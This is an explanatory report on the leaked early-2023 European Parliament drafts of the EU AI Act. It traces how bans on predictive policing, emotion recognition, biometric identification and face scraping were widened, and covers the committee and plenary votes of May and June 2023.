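# The leaked 2023 European Parliament drafts that widened the AI Act's bans

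## The original bans and the positions before 2023

In early 2023 the news site Euractiv reported on unpublished drafts in which members of the European Parliament rewrote the list of AI uses that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would ban. The drafts would have banned far more predictive policing, emotion recognition and facial recognition than the Act's original text. The full Parliament kept most of these added bans in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, which its negotiators then used as their starting point in talks with the EU's governments.

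### The Act's tiers and the Parliament's procedure

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Madiega (2023) describes its four tiers of risk in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament. Article 5 prohibits a handful of practices. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Annex III lists eight areas where such systems are used, including law enforcement and border control. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have only a duty of transparency, and all other systems have no new duties. The boundary between the top two tiers matters to a police force because it can use a high-risk tool that meets the requirements but not a prohibited one.

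The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments agree their common position, have an equal say over the final law. The Parliament's internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees shared responsibility for the bill. The co-rapporteurs who led the work were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Each political group had one or two "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate on its behalf.

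The co-rapporteurs first publish a draft report with their changes to the Commission's text. Other members then table many amendments, often contradictory. The co-rapporteurs and the shadow rapporteurs combine these into compromise amendments, each of which replaces several competing ones. The committees vote on the result, then the full Parliament does, and the adopted text is Parliament's mandate for the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission. The drafts that leaked in 2023 were compromise amendments, so nobody had yet voted on them.

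### Article 5 as the Commission wrote it

The Commission proposed four bans. Three covered manipulation by subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities. The fourth concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or another bodily trait with a database. The Commission proposed banning this only when police did it in real time, as people passed a camera, in publicly accessible places.

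Even that ban had three exceptions, which Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, describe in detail. Police could use real-time identification:

- to search for potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to detect, identify or prosecute someone suspected of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list that is punishable by at least three years in custody.

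The police needed permission first from a judge or an independent administrative authority, though in an emergency they could start and ask afterwards. A member state also had to choose to allow such uses, as Madiega notes, and the system still had to meet the high-risk requirements.

The ban left out many uses. Retrospective identification, which applies the same technique to recorded footage (the legal texts call it "post" identification), was classed as high-risk rather than banned. Shops, schools and transport companies could run live facial recognition if the system passed its checks. Emotion recognition, AI that infers a person's emotions or state of mind from data such as facial expression or voice, was high-risk when the police used it and elsewhere carried only a duty of transparency. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, who are sympathetic to the police, ask why the Commission appeared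 to trust private companies more than law enforcement. The question is reasonable, and campaigners raised a version of it too, but they wanted tighter rules for everyone.

The proposal also allowed predictive policing, which uses AI to estimate who will offend or where offences will occur. Annex III had two entries for it under law enforcement, one for assessing the risk that a particular person would offend or reoffend, and one for predicting an offence from profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour.

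### The objections of 2021

The first major objection came within two months. On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published the EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. They asked for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone for any purpose.

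They challenged the distinctions that the Commission had relied on. They argued that intrusiveness does not always depend on whether identification is live, because people will still think twice about attending a protest if the police can identify them from footage a week later. They also argued that private security cameras pose the same threat as police ones. On the exceptions, they argued that any large population will almost always contain enough wanted suspects to justify running the system continuously. This is the hardest of their points to answer, because it holds even if the Commission's exception for suspects is accepted.

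EDPB-EDPS cited the two entries on predictive policing in Annex III and asked the legislators to move them into Article 5, because they thought human dignity suffers when a computer classifies a person's future behaviour independently of that person's free will. They also wanted to ban emotion recognition, except for certain health and research uses.

The Parliament followed on 6 October 2021 with a non-binding resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Members adopted it by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary. Its passage on predictive policing drew on a visit to the United States in February 2020, when police in New York City and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members that they had phased out their programmes because of poor effectiveness, discriminatory impact and practical failure. The Parliament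 therefore opposed police use of AI to predict the behaviour of "individuals or groups" from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. This broad wording covered location data, which became contentious the following spring.

The resolution's demands on biometrics were uneven. Members asked for a permanent prohibition on automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints and other such features in public spaces. For facial recognition by police, they asked only for a moratorium until the technology met a list of conditions on bias, safeguards and proven necessity, with an exemption for identifying crime victims. A few paragraphs later, they called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data, including facial images, that leads to mass surveillance in public. The resolution can therefore be cited in support of either a ban on facial recognition or a pause,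 depending on the paragraph. Members called the scientific validity of emotion recognition contested but asked for no measures against it.

Some members of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament, had tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance but lost the vote, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. Two weeks later, however, the Parliament backed a wider remit for Europol, the EU's police agency, that would let it develop its own AI tools, as Computer Weekly recalled in *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*.

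### The draft report of April 2022

Benifei and Tudorache published their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022) on 20 April 2022. It had also leaked, and Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, had already seen a copy. Amendment 76 added predictive policing to Article 5. It prohibited the sale or use of AI for "individual risk assessments" of whether a person would offend or reoffend, or for predicting an offence from profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The wording closely follows the two entries in Annex III, so the co-rapporteurs in effect moved those entries from high-risk to prohibited, as the data protection authorities had asked. They justified the ban by citing human dignity, the presumption of innocence and the risk of discrimination.

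The ban on predictive policing was therefore public about ten months before the first of the 2023 leaks, but its scope was still unsettled. The draft covered forecasts about people but not software that marks neighbourhoods as likely sites of crime. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, called the prohibition a landmark but told Computer Weekly that profiling neighbourhoods can also increase discriminatory policing of racialised and poor communities. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials wanted the ban to cover places for much the same reason.

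Access Now, in *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, added that the draft did not cover predictions about groups. This is correct, because Amendment 76 applies only to assessments of individuals. The word "groups" at the end of the amendment describes the people whose past behaviour goes into an assessment.

The co-rapporteurs proposed no new bans on the other two technologies, remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. They said the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree", and remote biometric identification was not one of them. They did not change the Commission's ban on it or the ban's three exceptions. They widened the definition of emotion recognition to include systems that infer "thoughts" and "states of mind", and systems that use data such as pulse or keystrokes, even if the data did not identify anyone. More products would have counted as emotion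 recognition, which would have remained legal.

### Renew changes its mind

Members tabled several thousand amendments in June 2022, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*. Some supported the co-rapporteurs' position on predictive policing. Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022) includes one from a Renew member stating that AI that predicts individual offending for the police should be prohibited.

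The larger dispute was over facial recognition. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that campaigns against biometric surveillance, counted the positions taken in the amendments and published the results in *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*. It found that 24 members asked for a ban on all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or retrospective. Another 18 wanted to ban real-time identification by anyone, without exceptions, but not retrospective identification. Fourteen accepted a ban in principle but wanted it less restrictive, and three thought the technology should be classified as high-risk instead of banned.

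The campaign also claimed that its 24 champions "represent" 158 members. The 24 signatures are more reliable evidence of support than the larger figure, which attributes negotiators' views to their whole groups. Some members did table amendments on behalf of their group, but others signed for themselves.

Tudorache's position mattered because the co-rapporteurs had no common line without him. In 2021 he had called a prohibition the wrong approach, and early in 2022 he still saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in policing. By September he was telling Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group, Renew, now supported a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Renew had looked at exemptions for the police and concluded that control and accountability would be too difficult. With S&D and the Greens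 already in favour, Tudorache described the ban as the prevailing position in the Parliament.

The ban that headlines called total applied to technology that scans crowds "indiscriminately and in real-time", as IAPP's *Bloc of EU lawmakers throws support behind total facial recognition ban* describes it. Renew had given up the three exceptions but had not agreed to ban retrospective identification. In mid-September, Reclaim Your Face still listed that ban as the one demand on which Tudorache needed convincing.

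### The Council goes the other way

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, while the Parliament's largest groups were still arguing and its committees had missed their planned vote at the end of November. The Council's text kept real-time identification legal under exceptions and added to them. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas report that it would also let police use the technology to pursue offences outside the arrest warrant list, if national law punished them with at least five years in prison. Emotion recognition by police remained high-risk, but police would not have to tell people about it when preventing, detecting or investigating crime, since suspects who know may behave differently.

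The Council tightened the rules on police use in one respect, extending them to private bodies working on behalf of the police, which closed an obvious loophole. But Madiega's list of the Council's main changes contains no ban on predictive policing, and the Council and the Parliament were already diverging on live facial recognition before the Parliament had settled its own text.

### Where the groups stood at the start of 2023

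Remote biometric identification is the technology on which the groups had shown their hands most clearly.

| Group | Position on remote biometric identification in public |
|---|---|
| The Left | Its shadow rapporteur Kateřina Konečná backed the campaign for a full ban |
| Greens/EFA | For a ban |
| S&D | For a ban; Benifei wanted it to cover recorded footage as well |
| Renew Europe | For a ban on real-time use without exceptions; Tudorache unpersuaded on recorded footage |
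| EPP | Both shadow rapporteurs wanted a looser ban; three members wanted none |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Some members wanted a looser ban; others tabled amendments pulling both ways |
| Identity and Democracy (ID), on the far right | Some members wanted a looser ban |

The EPP's position looks softer in this account than it was. Agence Europe wrote in June 2023, in *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*, that the group had long opposed the ban on real-time identification. The two accounts are compatible, because a ban "in principle" with generous exceptions for the police is more or less what the Commission had proposed.

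S&D and Renew had committed themselves, through their co-rapporteurs, to a ban on predictive policing that makes forecasts about individuals. The positions of the EPP, ECR and ID are less clear. Many of their members voted against the resolution of October 2021, but it covered so much else that a vote against it is weak evidence of opposition to this ban. Reclaim Your Face counted only positions on biometric identification.

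Emotion recognition was the least settled of the three. Reclaim Your Face welcomed proposals from "several MEPs" to ban it, without attributing them to any political group. Biometric Update reported that conservative members were pushing to narrow the high-risk category in general. The only text Benifei and Tudorache had published together left emotion recognition legal everywhere, including in police stations.

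## What the leaked drafts said, February to April 2023

The drafts that reached the press in early 2023 were working papers. Benifei and Tudorache wrote their compromise amendments in batches, each on a few articles or an annex, and revised them after hearing from the other groups' negotiators, so a clause in one batch could be gone from the next. By 22 March the groups had discussed 14 batches, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023).

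### How the texts got out

Much of what outsiders knew about these drafts came from Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the Act for Euractiv. The site described the texts as "seen" or "obtained" by Euractiv and often gave the date the co-rapporteurs had circulated them, but it did not say who had leaked them. Other outlets then retold its reports. The drafts came out in more than one leak, and most of the reporting paraphrased them instead of reproducing them.

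Covington, a law firm that advises large technology companies, quoted parts of drafts dated 16 January, 15 February and 3 March on its blog, Inside Privacy (2023). The 15 February draft is the useful one for the bans.

The best-known public collection of the Act's papers, the *Documents* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not include these drafts. The page copies a list made by Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the EPP member Axel Voss. It has more than a dozen of the Council's working drafts, but for the lead committees it lists nothing between the amendments of June 2022 and the text adopted in June 2023.

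A later version, the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), is still available in full on the website of Japan's communications ministry. It is dated 9 May, two days before the committees voted. Allowing for some technical editing, it is good evidence of what the groups agreed in late April, but it does not show what the co-rapporteurs were proposing in February.

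### February: two new bans, and emotion recognition still legal

On Monday 6 February the co-rapporteurs circulated a new version of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. They wanted to ban live identification in publicly accessible spaces altogether, as PYMNTS (2023) relayed from Euractiv, so the annex listed only retrospective identification for those spaces. For private spaces it listed both, and it also included emotion recognition. The ban on predictive policing remained, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise amendments for EU AI Act high-risk areas*.

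The co-rapporteurs seem to have retreated on recorded footage. Ancona (2023), writing for The Good Lobby, which campaigned for a full ban, recalls that in October 2022 they had proposed to ban retrospective identification as well and to remove every exception, and that the EPP objected. If that is right, they had dropped the ban on retrospective identification by February, since it makes little sense to set conditions for a use that will be illegal.

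A five-hour meeting with the shadow rapporteurs followed in Strasbourg on 15 February. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) had predicted decisions there and a committee vote in March. The members left without an overall agreement, but the draft Covington quoted on the bans is dated that day.

The draft's predictive policing clause prohibited AI that assesses the risk of a person offending or reoffending, or that predicts an offence. It covered predictions based on profiling, on "personality traits and characteristics, including the person's location", or on the past criminal behaviour of people or groups. Most of this repeats the draft report of April 2022, but the words about location are new.

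Those words partly meet the demand of the campaigners who wanted the ban to cover neighbourhoods as well as people, but it is unclear how far. Read literally, they treat location as one of a person's characteristics, so a tool that raises someone's risk score because of their postcode would be illegal. A map of streets where burglaries are likely is a harder case because it includes no individuals. Its seller could argue that the software profiles nobody, and an opponent could reply that a district's crime records describe the past behaviour of a group. The co-rapporteurs kept the phrase in May, so the later text does not settle the question either.

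The draft of 15 February also added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal, on AI that builds or enlarges facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of people's pictures from social media or security cameras. The ban restricted the supply of facial images that remote biometric identification depends on. Because it covered only untargeted scraping, police would not have broken it by collecting pictures of one suspect.

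Inside Privacy quotes a draft entry in Annex III for systems that infer personal characteristics from biometric or similar data, "including emotion recognition systems". This was stricter on shops and employers than the Commission's text, but potentially looser on the police. The Commission had automatically classed police emotion recognition tools as high-risk, but the members had decided that a use listed in Annex III would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

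According to Inside Privacy, the Parliament's negotiators also wanted to stop companies based in the EU from selling prohibited systems abroad. An EU-based company whose product moved from the high-risk list to Article 5 would therefore have lost its export market as well as its European one.

The co-rapporteurs sent round another revision on Friday 24 February, covering almost all the batches. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported that the revision extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. According to notes in the margin, the preamble would explain two other bans more fully. One was on subliminal techniques, where the members wanted to clarify how the ban related to advertising. The other was on biometric categorisation, which means using people's bodily data to sort them by characteristics such as ethnicity or sex.

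### The talks of April

The bans were among the last things the groups settled. Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that the groups agreed on a definition of AI in March and decided on 29 March that every user of a high-risk system would have to assess its impact. The committees were then due to vote on 26 April, but that date also slipped because ChatGPT and similar systems had prompted members to reconsider parts of the text, according to Agence Europe.

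At a political meeting on Thursday 13 April, members settled several important parts of the Act. The list of bans could still divide the Parliament, as Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported two weeks later. Around that time, a new proposal would have banned AI tools for the general monitoring of interpersonal communications, meaning the scanning of people's private messages.

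The EPP opposed this, and the other groups dropped it. Euractiv reported that in exchange the EPP had to accept a wider ban on biometric identification, which until then had covered only live use. Under the deal, reached on 27 April, police could use the technology on recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

Supporters of a ban on retrospective identification had been asking for it since 2021 without success, and they got most of it in this exchange by giving up an idea that was about two weeks old. That idea concerned messages and had little to do with the ban, which concerned cameras.

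The European Parliament's draft of 9 May shows how narrow the remaining opening was. It prohibited the analysis of recorded footage from public spaces by retrospective identification unless the search was:

- authorised in advance, in accordance with EU law;
- carried out for law enforcement;
- targeted, and strictly necessary;
- connected to a specific serious offence that had already taken place.

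The draft referred to Article 83(1) of the EU treaty for the meaning of "serious". That article's list includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime but not murder as such. The draft called the approval "pre-judicial authorisation", and Euractiv's report of the deal used a similar phrase. The members presumably meant "prior judicial approval", the wording Mangin used in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*.

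Several uses that the February text allowed under conditions would now be banned. A shopping centre could not run facial recognition on last week's recordings, because only law enforcement had an exception. Police could not search footage for a missing child unless they could connect the case to a listed crime. They also could not identify everyone at a demonstration, the use that had worried the data protection authorities in 2021.

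### Benefits fraud and the predictive policing ban

The deal also extended the ban on predictive policing from criminal offences to administrative ones. Euractiv attributed the extension to the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a flawed algorithm had contributed to thousands of families being wrongly accused of fraud. A ban limited to crime seemed too narrow because an authority that suspects a family of benefit fraud can cut off the money and demand repayment without bringing a criminal charge.

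It is less certain that the new wording would have covered the Dutch system. In the European Parliament's draft of 9 May, the clause in Article 5 applied to anyone who sold or used such a tool. The preamble's explanation of the clause mentions fraud prediction but describes systems used "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf". The tax administration ran the Dutch benefits. A court would probably have found the system illegal if it followed the article, but might not have if it relied on the preamble.

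Under the same draft, AI that evaluates eligibility for public benefits stayed on the high-risk list. A welfare office could therefore have used software that met the high-risk requirements to check a claim against the rules. But the office would have risked breaking the law if the software scored the claimant as a likely fraudster, which a program that checks eligibility may also do in practice.

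### When the emotion recognition ban appeared

The ban on emotion recognition was added late. The technology was on the high-risk list on 6 and 15 February. Bertuzzi's report on the revision of 24 February covers the changes to the prohibited practices but doesn't mention emotion recognition. The ban then appears in accounts of the deal of 27 April. The members must have agreed on it between 15 February and 27 April, probably after 24 February, though its absence from a news report is weak evidence.

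Those accounts differ on what the ban covered. Euractiv listed law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education, while Mangin listed health instead of education. The draft of 9 May matches Euractiv's list. It prohibited AI that infers a person's emotions in "law enforcement, border management, in workplace and education institutions", but hospitals could still use it.

The preamble to the European Parliament's draft gave scientific reasons for banning emotion recognition. No common set of facial or bodily movements reliably goes with a given emotion, and expressions vary between cultures and even within one person. These objections apply wherever the technology is used, whether on suspects or shoppers. The drafters limited the ban to four areas because they thought the risk of abuse was greatest there, and they left other emotion recognition on the high-risk list.

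Under the drafts, police and border authorities could still use "polygraphs and similar tools" as high-risk systems where other laws permitted them. A lie detector that works from signs of stress in the face or voice comes very close to inferring an emotion, and the drafts had no rule for telling the two apart.

The table compares the February texts with the draft of 9 May. Only the 15 February entries are based on quoted wording, while those from 6 and 24 February are based on press reports.

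| Practice | February 2023 | 9 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Ban covering a "criminal offence" (15 February) | Ban covering a "criminal or administrative offence" |
| Scraping faces for databases | Ban covering "social media profiles or CCTV footage" (15 February) | Ban covering "the internet or CCTV footage" |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk (15 February) | Ban in four areas, high-risk elsewhere |
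| Social scoring | Ban extended to private companies (24 February) | Ban for public and private bodies |
| Live identification in public | Ban (6 February) | Ban without exceptions |
| Retrospective identification in public | High-risk (6 February) | Ban, except for authorised searches over a specific serious crime |

Replacing "social media profiles" with "the internet" extended the scraping clause to photographs taken from news sites, company pages and personal blogs.

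The members argued over the word "purposeful" in the ban on manipulation, since intent to manipulate can be hard to prove. Euractiv reported that they kept the word to avoid making the ban too broad.

### The pledge not to reopen the text

Such a bargain is fragile because any group can table its own amendments before a vote, trying to win back a concession it made in private while keeping what it received in return. The groups therefore promised not to do this. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that all the groups would have to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), published on 10 May, also reported that the shadow rapporteurs had agreed to support every compromise.

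The EPP had a partial exemption, which Euractiv connected with the group's strong law enforcement faction. It agreed not to table "key" votes, meaning votes that might threaten its support for the whole Act if they went against it, but it might still try to change the ban on retrospective identification. This made the exchange over private messages less even, because the ban on scanning them was gone for good from the Parliament's text, while the EPP could still challenge the ban it had accepted in return.

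Some of Renew's members also disliked parts of the list of bans, according to Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*, and Tudorache said he would be holding his breath "until the last second". Euractiv reported in April that the exemption concerned recorded footage. It mentioned no similar freedom for the EPP on live identification, and the groups fell out over this before the June vote.

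## The votes of May and June 2023 and the text of the mandate

The lead committees voted on 11 May 2023, two weeks after the groups reached their deal. They adopted the whole text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. At the EPP's request, they voted separately on the ban on remote biometric identification, which passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. The co-rapporteurs had thought this second vote might be close, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.

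The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) shows how each member voted on the whole text. It lists 83 names in favour, one fewer than the announced total.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| S&D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ID | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| ECR | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 2 | 0 | 0 |

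The Left's members voted against the text because they found it too weak. Konečná, their shadow rapporteur, complained a month later that AI used to judge job applicants or decide on dismissals would not automatically count as high-risk.

The roll call does not cover the biometric vote, but the group totals give a rough idea of how each group voted. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left had 57 members voting that day, and 58 members supported the ban. The EPP opposed the ban and had 29 members voting, but only ten members across all groups voted against it. Unless attendance changed a lot between the two votes, most EPP members did not vote against the ban. It would have passed by 58 to 46 even if everyone who abstained had voted against it.

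### The EPP's amendments and the April pledge

On the morning of the committee vote, Axel Voss, who had negotiated for the EPP in the civil liberties committee, set out the group's position in the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023). The group wanted police to remain able to use biometric recognition to find victims such as missing children, prevent imminent threats and investigate crimes. It lost that day and tried again in the full Parliament.

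By the 7 June deadline it had tabled amendments that would allow live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects wanted for serious crimes. These exceptions were roughly the same as those the Commission proposed in 2021.

The other groups accused the EPP of breaking the April pledge not to reopen the text. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations* relays anonymous comments both sides made to Euractiv. A Parliament official said the agreement had been "no group amendments" and feared that other groups would now want changes too. An EPP representative called the accusation fake news and said the group had kept the right to table amendments on this subject. According to The European Conservative, other groups disputed that any such agreement existed.

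That denial is hard to accept, because the EPP did have some freedom here. Euractiv had reported an exemption for the group in April, before the dispute over it began. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* quotes Benifei himself as saying, just before the committee vote, that the separate vote on biometrics concerned "a point that is not part of the compromise".

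It is unclear whether the EPP broke its pledge, because the press reports only paraphrase it. The exemption Euractiv described in April concerned recorded footage, while the June amendments concerned live cameras. Asking for a separate vote on a clause is also a smaller step than tabling a replacement for it. If the official's version of the pledge is right, the EPP did break it, since Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, told the Parliament that they had tabled the change "as the EPP".

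Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, responded to the EPP by proposing an amendment to ban AI that analyses people's behaviour. The Left, which had not supported the text in committee, sought an amendment to ban all use of biometric identification by the authorities.

The EPP obtained the exception for recorded footage before the defeat of 11 May. The draft of 9 May already contained it, and the Parliament's press release on the committee vote lists it as part of the text just adopted. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* wrongly dates the exception to after the defeat. The EPP already had the exception when it tabled its amendments, which helps to explain why, as Agence Europe reported, they came as a surprise.

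There are hints that the EPP's own negotiators disliked the amendments, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from the debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked Andreas Schwab of the EPP whether he thought it right to stab his own group's rapporteurs in the back. Schwab denied that the group was doing so, saying it had also requested a separate vote in committee and its position had been clear from the start.

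Lagodinsky was an opponent asking a hostile question, so his question does not prove that anyone objected. But Deirdre Clune, who had negotiated for the EPP in the internal market committee, spoke for the group that day without defending the exceptions. Voss did not defend them in his speech either, though he had asked for much the same thing on 11 May.

### The debate of 13 June

Lenaers gave the example of a missing child, saying that 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours, so every second counts. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused several groups on the left of refusing to use AI to protect children, arrest criminals and prevent terrorism. Both men had voted a month earlier for the committee text, which included the live ban.

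Didier was exaggerating, because the text did let police use facial recognition on recorded footage of public places. Under the April conditions, they would have needed judicial authorisation, and the search had to be targeted, strictly necessary and connected to a specific serious offence under Article 83(1) of the EU treaty that had already taken place. After a bombing, for example, detectives could have looked for the bomber in recordings from station cameras. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that Tudorache said after the vote that police could still use the technology after a serious crime, with a judge's permission.

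The trouble is that these conditions fit the EPP's three cases badly.

Article 83(1) covers human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, but not kidnapping as such, so a missing child who had wandered off, or whom a parent had taken, would not have qualified. The procedure could also be slow, because the Parliament's clause on recorded footage had no emergency provision like the one in the Commission's rules for live identification.

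The Commission had defined live identification to include "limited short delays", so that nobody could evade the rules by waiting a moment. The members deleted the word "short". A search of ten-minute-old footage might therefore have counted as live, and the ban on live use had no exceptions.

So Lenaers was right that the text left police without a fast option. But his statistic covers only abducted children who were killed, and it doesn't show that a camera network would have found them in time. He gave no example of a network that had found a child in time.

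The exception only partly covered the prevention of terrorism. It required an offence that had already happened, but EU law already treats some preparations for an attack, such as training for it, as crimes in themselves. Police with evidence of a plot might therefore have obtained permission to search recordings for the plotters, though they could not have tracked them live.

The gap was widest for wanted suspects. The Commission's exception used the European Arrest Warrant list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but Article 83(1) names none of these. Police looking for a murder suspect with no link to terrorism, organised crime or another listed offence could not have run facial recognition on footage recorded the day before, even with a judge's approval. This was probably the EPP's best argument, but neither Didier nor Lenaers used it.

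Tudorache, speaking for the other side, addressed this point briefly, telling the Parliament that "we don't want mass surveillance" and that this was what China did. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP objected that colleagues kept bringing up China to silence a legitimate discussion about security. His objection was fair, because the EPP was proposing exceptions that needed advance approval, and China's use of cameras doesn't show whether such exceptions would work.

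Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian S&D member, said that the amendments would make the bans meaningless. He also argued that criminals would evade the cameras while innocent people suffered from the errors. His example was a Pentagon test in which soldiers got past an AI system by somersaulting, using cardboard boxes and disguising one soldier as a tree. That system was meant to detect human figures, so the example is barely relevant to matching faces to a database. Vitanov added that a flawed technology is flawed regardless of who uses it or why. By that reasoning, it is also flawed when used on recorded footage, which the compromise he was defending allowed.

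Patrick Breyer made the stronger argument that courts always have thousands of people on their wanted lists, so exceptions for wanted people could justify running the cameras all the time. In his press release the next day, *Historic vote* (2023), he added that a live search for even one person means scanning everybody who walks past. The data protection authorities had made a similar objection in 2021.

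Judicial approval does not fully answer the objection, because even if judges properly approved each search, the system would never be switched off. Pilar del Castillo Vera of the EPP came closest to answering it when she said that each use should also have a time limit. Searching recordings also scans innocent passers-by, but under the compromise a judge would have tied each search to a crime that had already happened.

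### The votes of 14 June

The next day, the full Parliament rejected all the EPP's amendments on live identification, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. The exact vote figures are harder to establish.

Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report 335 votes for the ban and 235 against. They must be right about which side had 335, since an EPP amendment with that many votes in favour would have passed. But the figures may come from a separate roll call on amendments 220 to 223, listed in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), rather than from a vote on an EPP amendment. In those amendments, the committees had deleted the Commission's three exceptions and extended the live ban beyond the police. A vote in favour of them was a vote for the ban, which would fit the press report.

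*European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society*, by the campaign network EDRi, puts the majorities at between 38 and 94 members, but 335 to 235 is a majority of 100. Either EDRi left that vote out of its range or one of the figures is wrong.

The other reported result does fit EDRi's range. The EPP had proposed a recital, a passage in the Act's preamble, saying that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal lost by 327 votes to 233, a margin of 94.

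The EPP had 177 members, so at least 56 of the votes for its recital came from outside the group. This supports Schwab's statement in the debate that many members well outside the EPP wanted these exceptions. Alessandro Panza of ID, for example, had urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism.

Some on the right also opposed the exceptions, so Didier's picture of a security-minded right facing an ideological left was too simple. Rob Rooken of ECR spoke against identification in public, both live and from recordings, because he expected exceptions for terrorists and missing children to be extended to other suspects. Markus Buchheit, of the German far-right party AfD, compared the EPP's plan to surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party in The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*.

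Breyer's proposed ban on automated behavioural surveillance failed by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, enough to have changed the result. This technology looks for conduct classed as unusual and can do so without identifying anyone, so the ban on live identification did not cover it. Under the Parliament's text, a city could not have used its cameras to pick out a named person in a passing crowd, but it might have used them to alert the police to somebody loitering.

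Members then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it. If so, the group kept the other half of its April promise, not to let a defeat on biometrics threaten its support for the Act. But Benifei criticized the group over the amendments. "It's better to respect pacts," he said, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso. "Otherwise, you lose face." The first trilogue began that evening.

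### The bans in the adopted text

The full Parliament made no changes to the committees' version, according to Table.Media. The text Parliament adopted, P9_TA(2023)0236, therefore contains the bans as they stood in May. The table compares them with the drafts that leaked earlier in the year.

| Practice | What the mandate banned | What had changed since the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Assessing the risk that people will offend, or predicting offences, from profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes | The February wording survived, including location; the April deal added administrative offences |
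| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education | High-risk in mid-February; a ban since the April deal |
| Live identification | Any use in publicly accessible spaces | Survived from 6 February without exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Use on recorded footage of public spaces, except for authorised searches over a serious crime | High-risk on 6 February; a ban since the April deal |
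| Scraping faces | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Survived; "the internet" replaced "social media profiles" |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapy with consent | Survived; the February revision had promised a fuller explanation in the preamble |
| Social scoring | Scoring by anyone, public or private, that leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment | The extension to private companies of 24 February survived |
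| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | The disputed word "purposeful" survived as "purposefully" |

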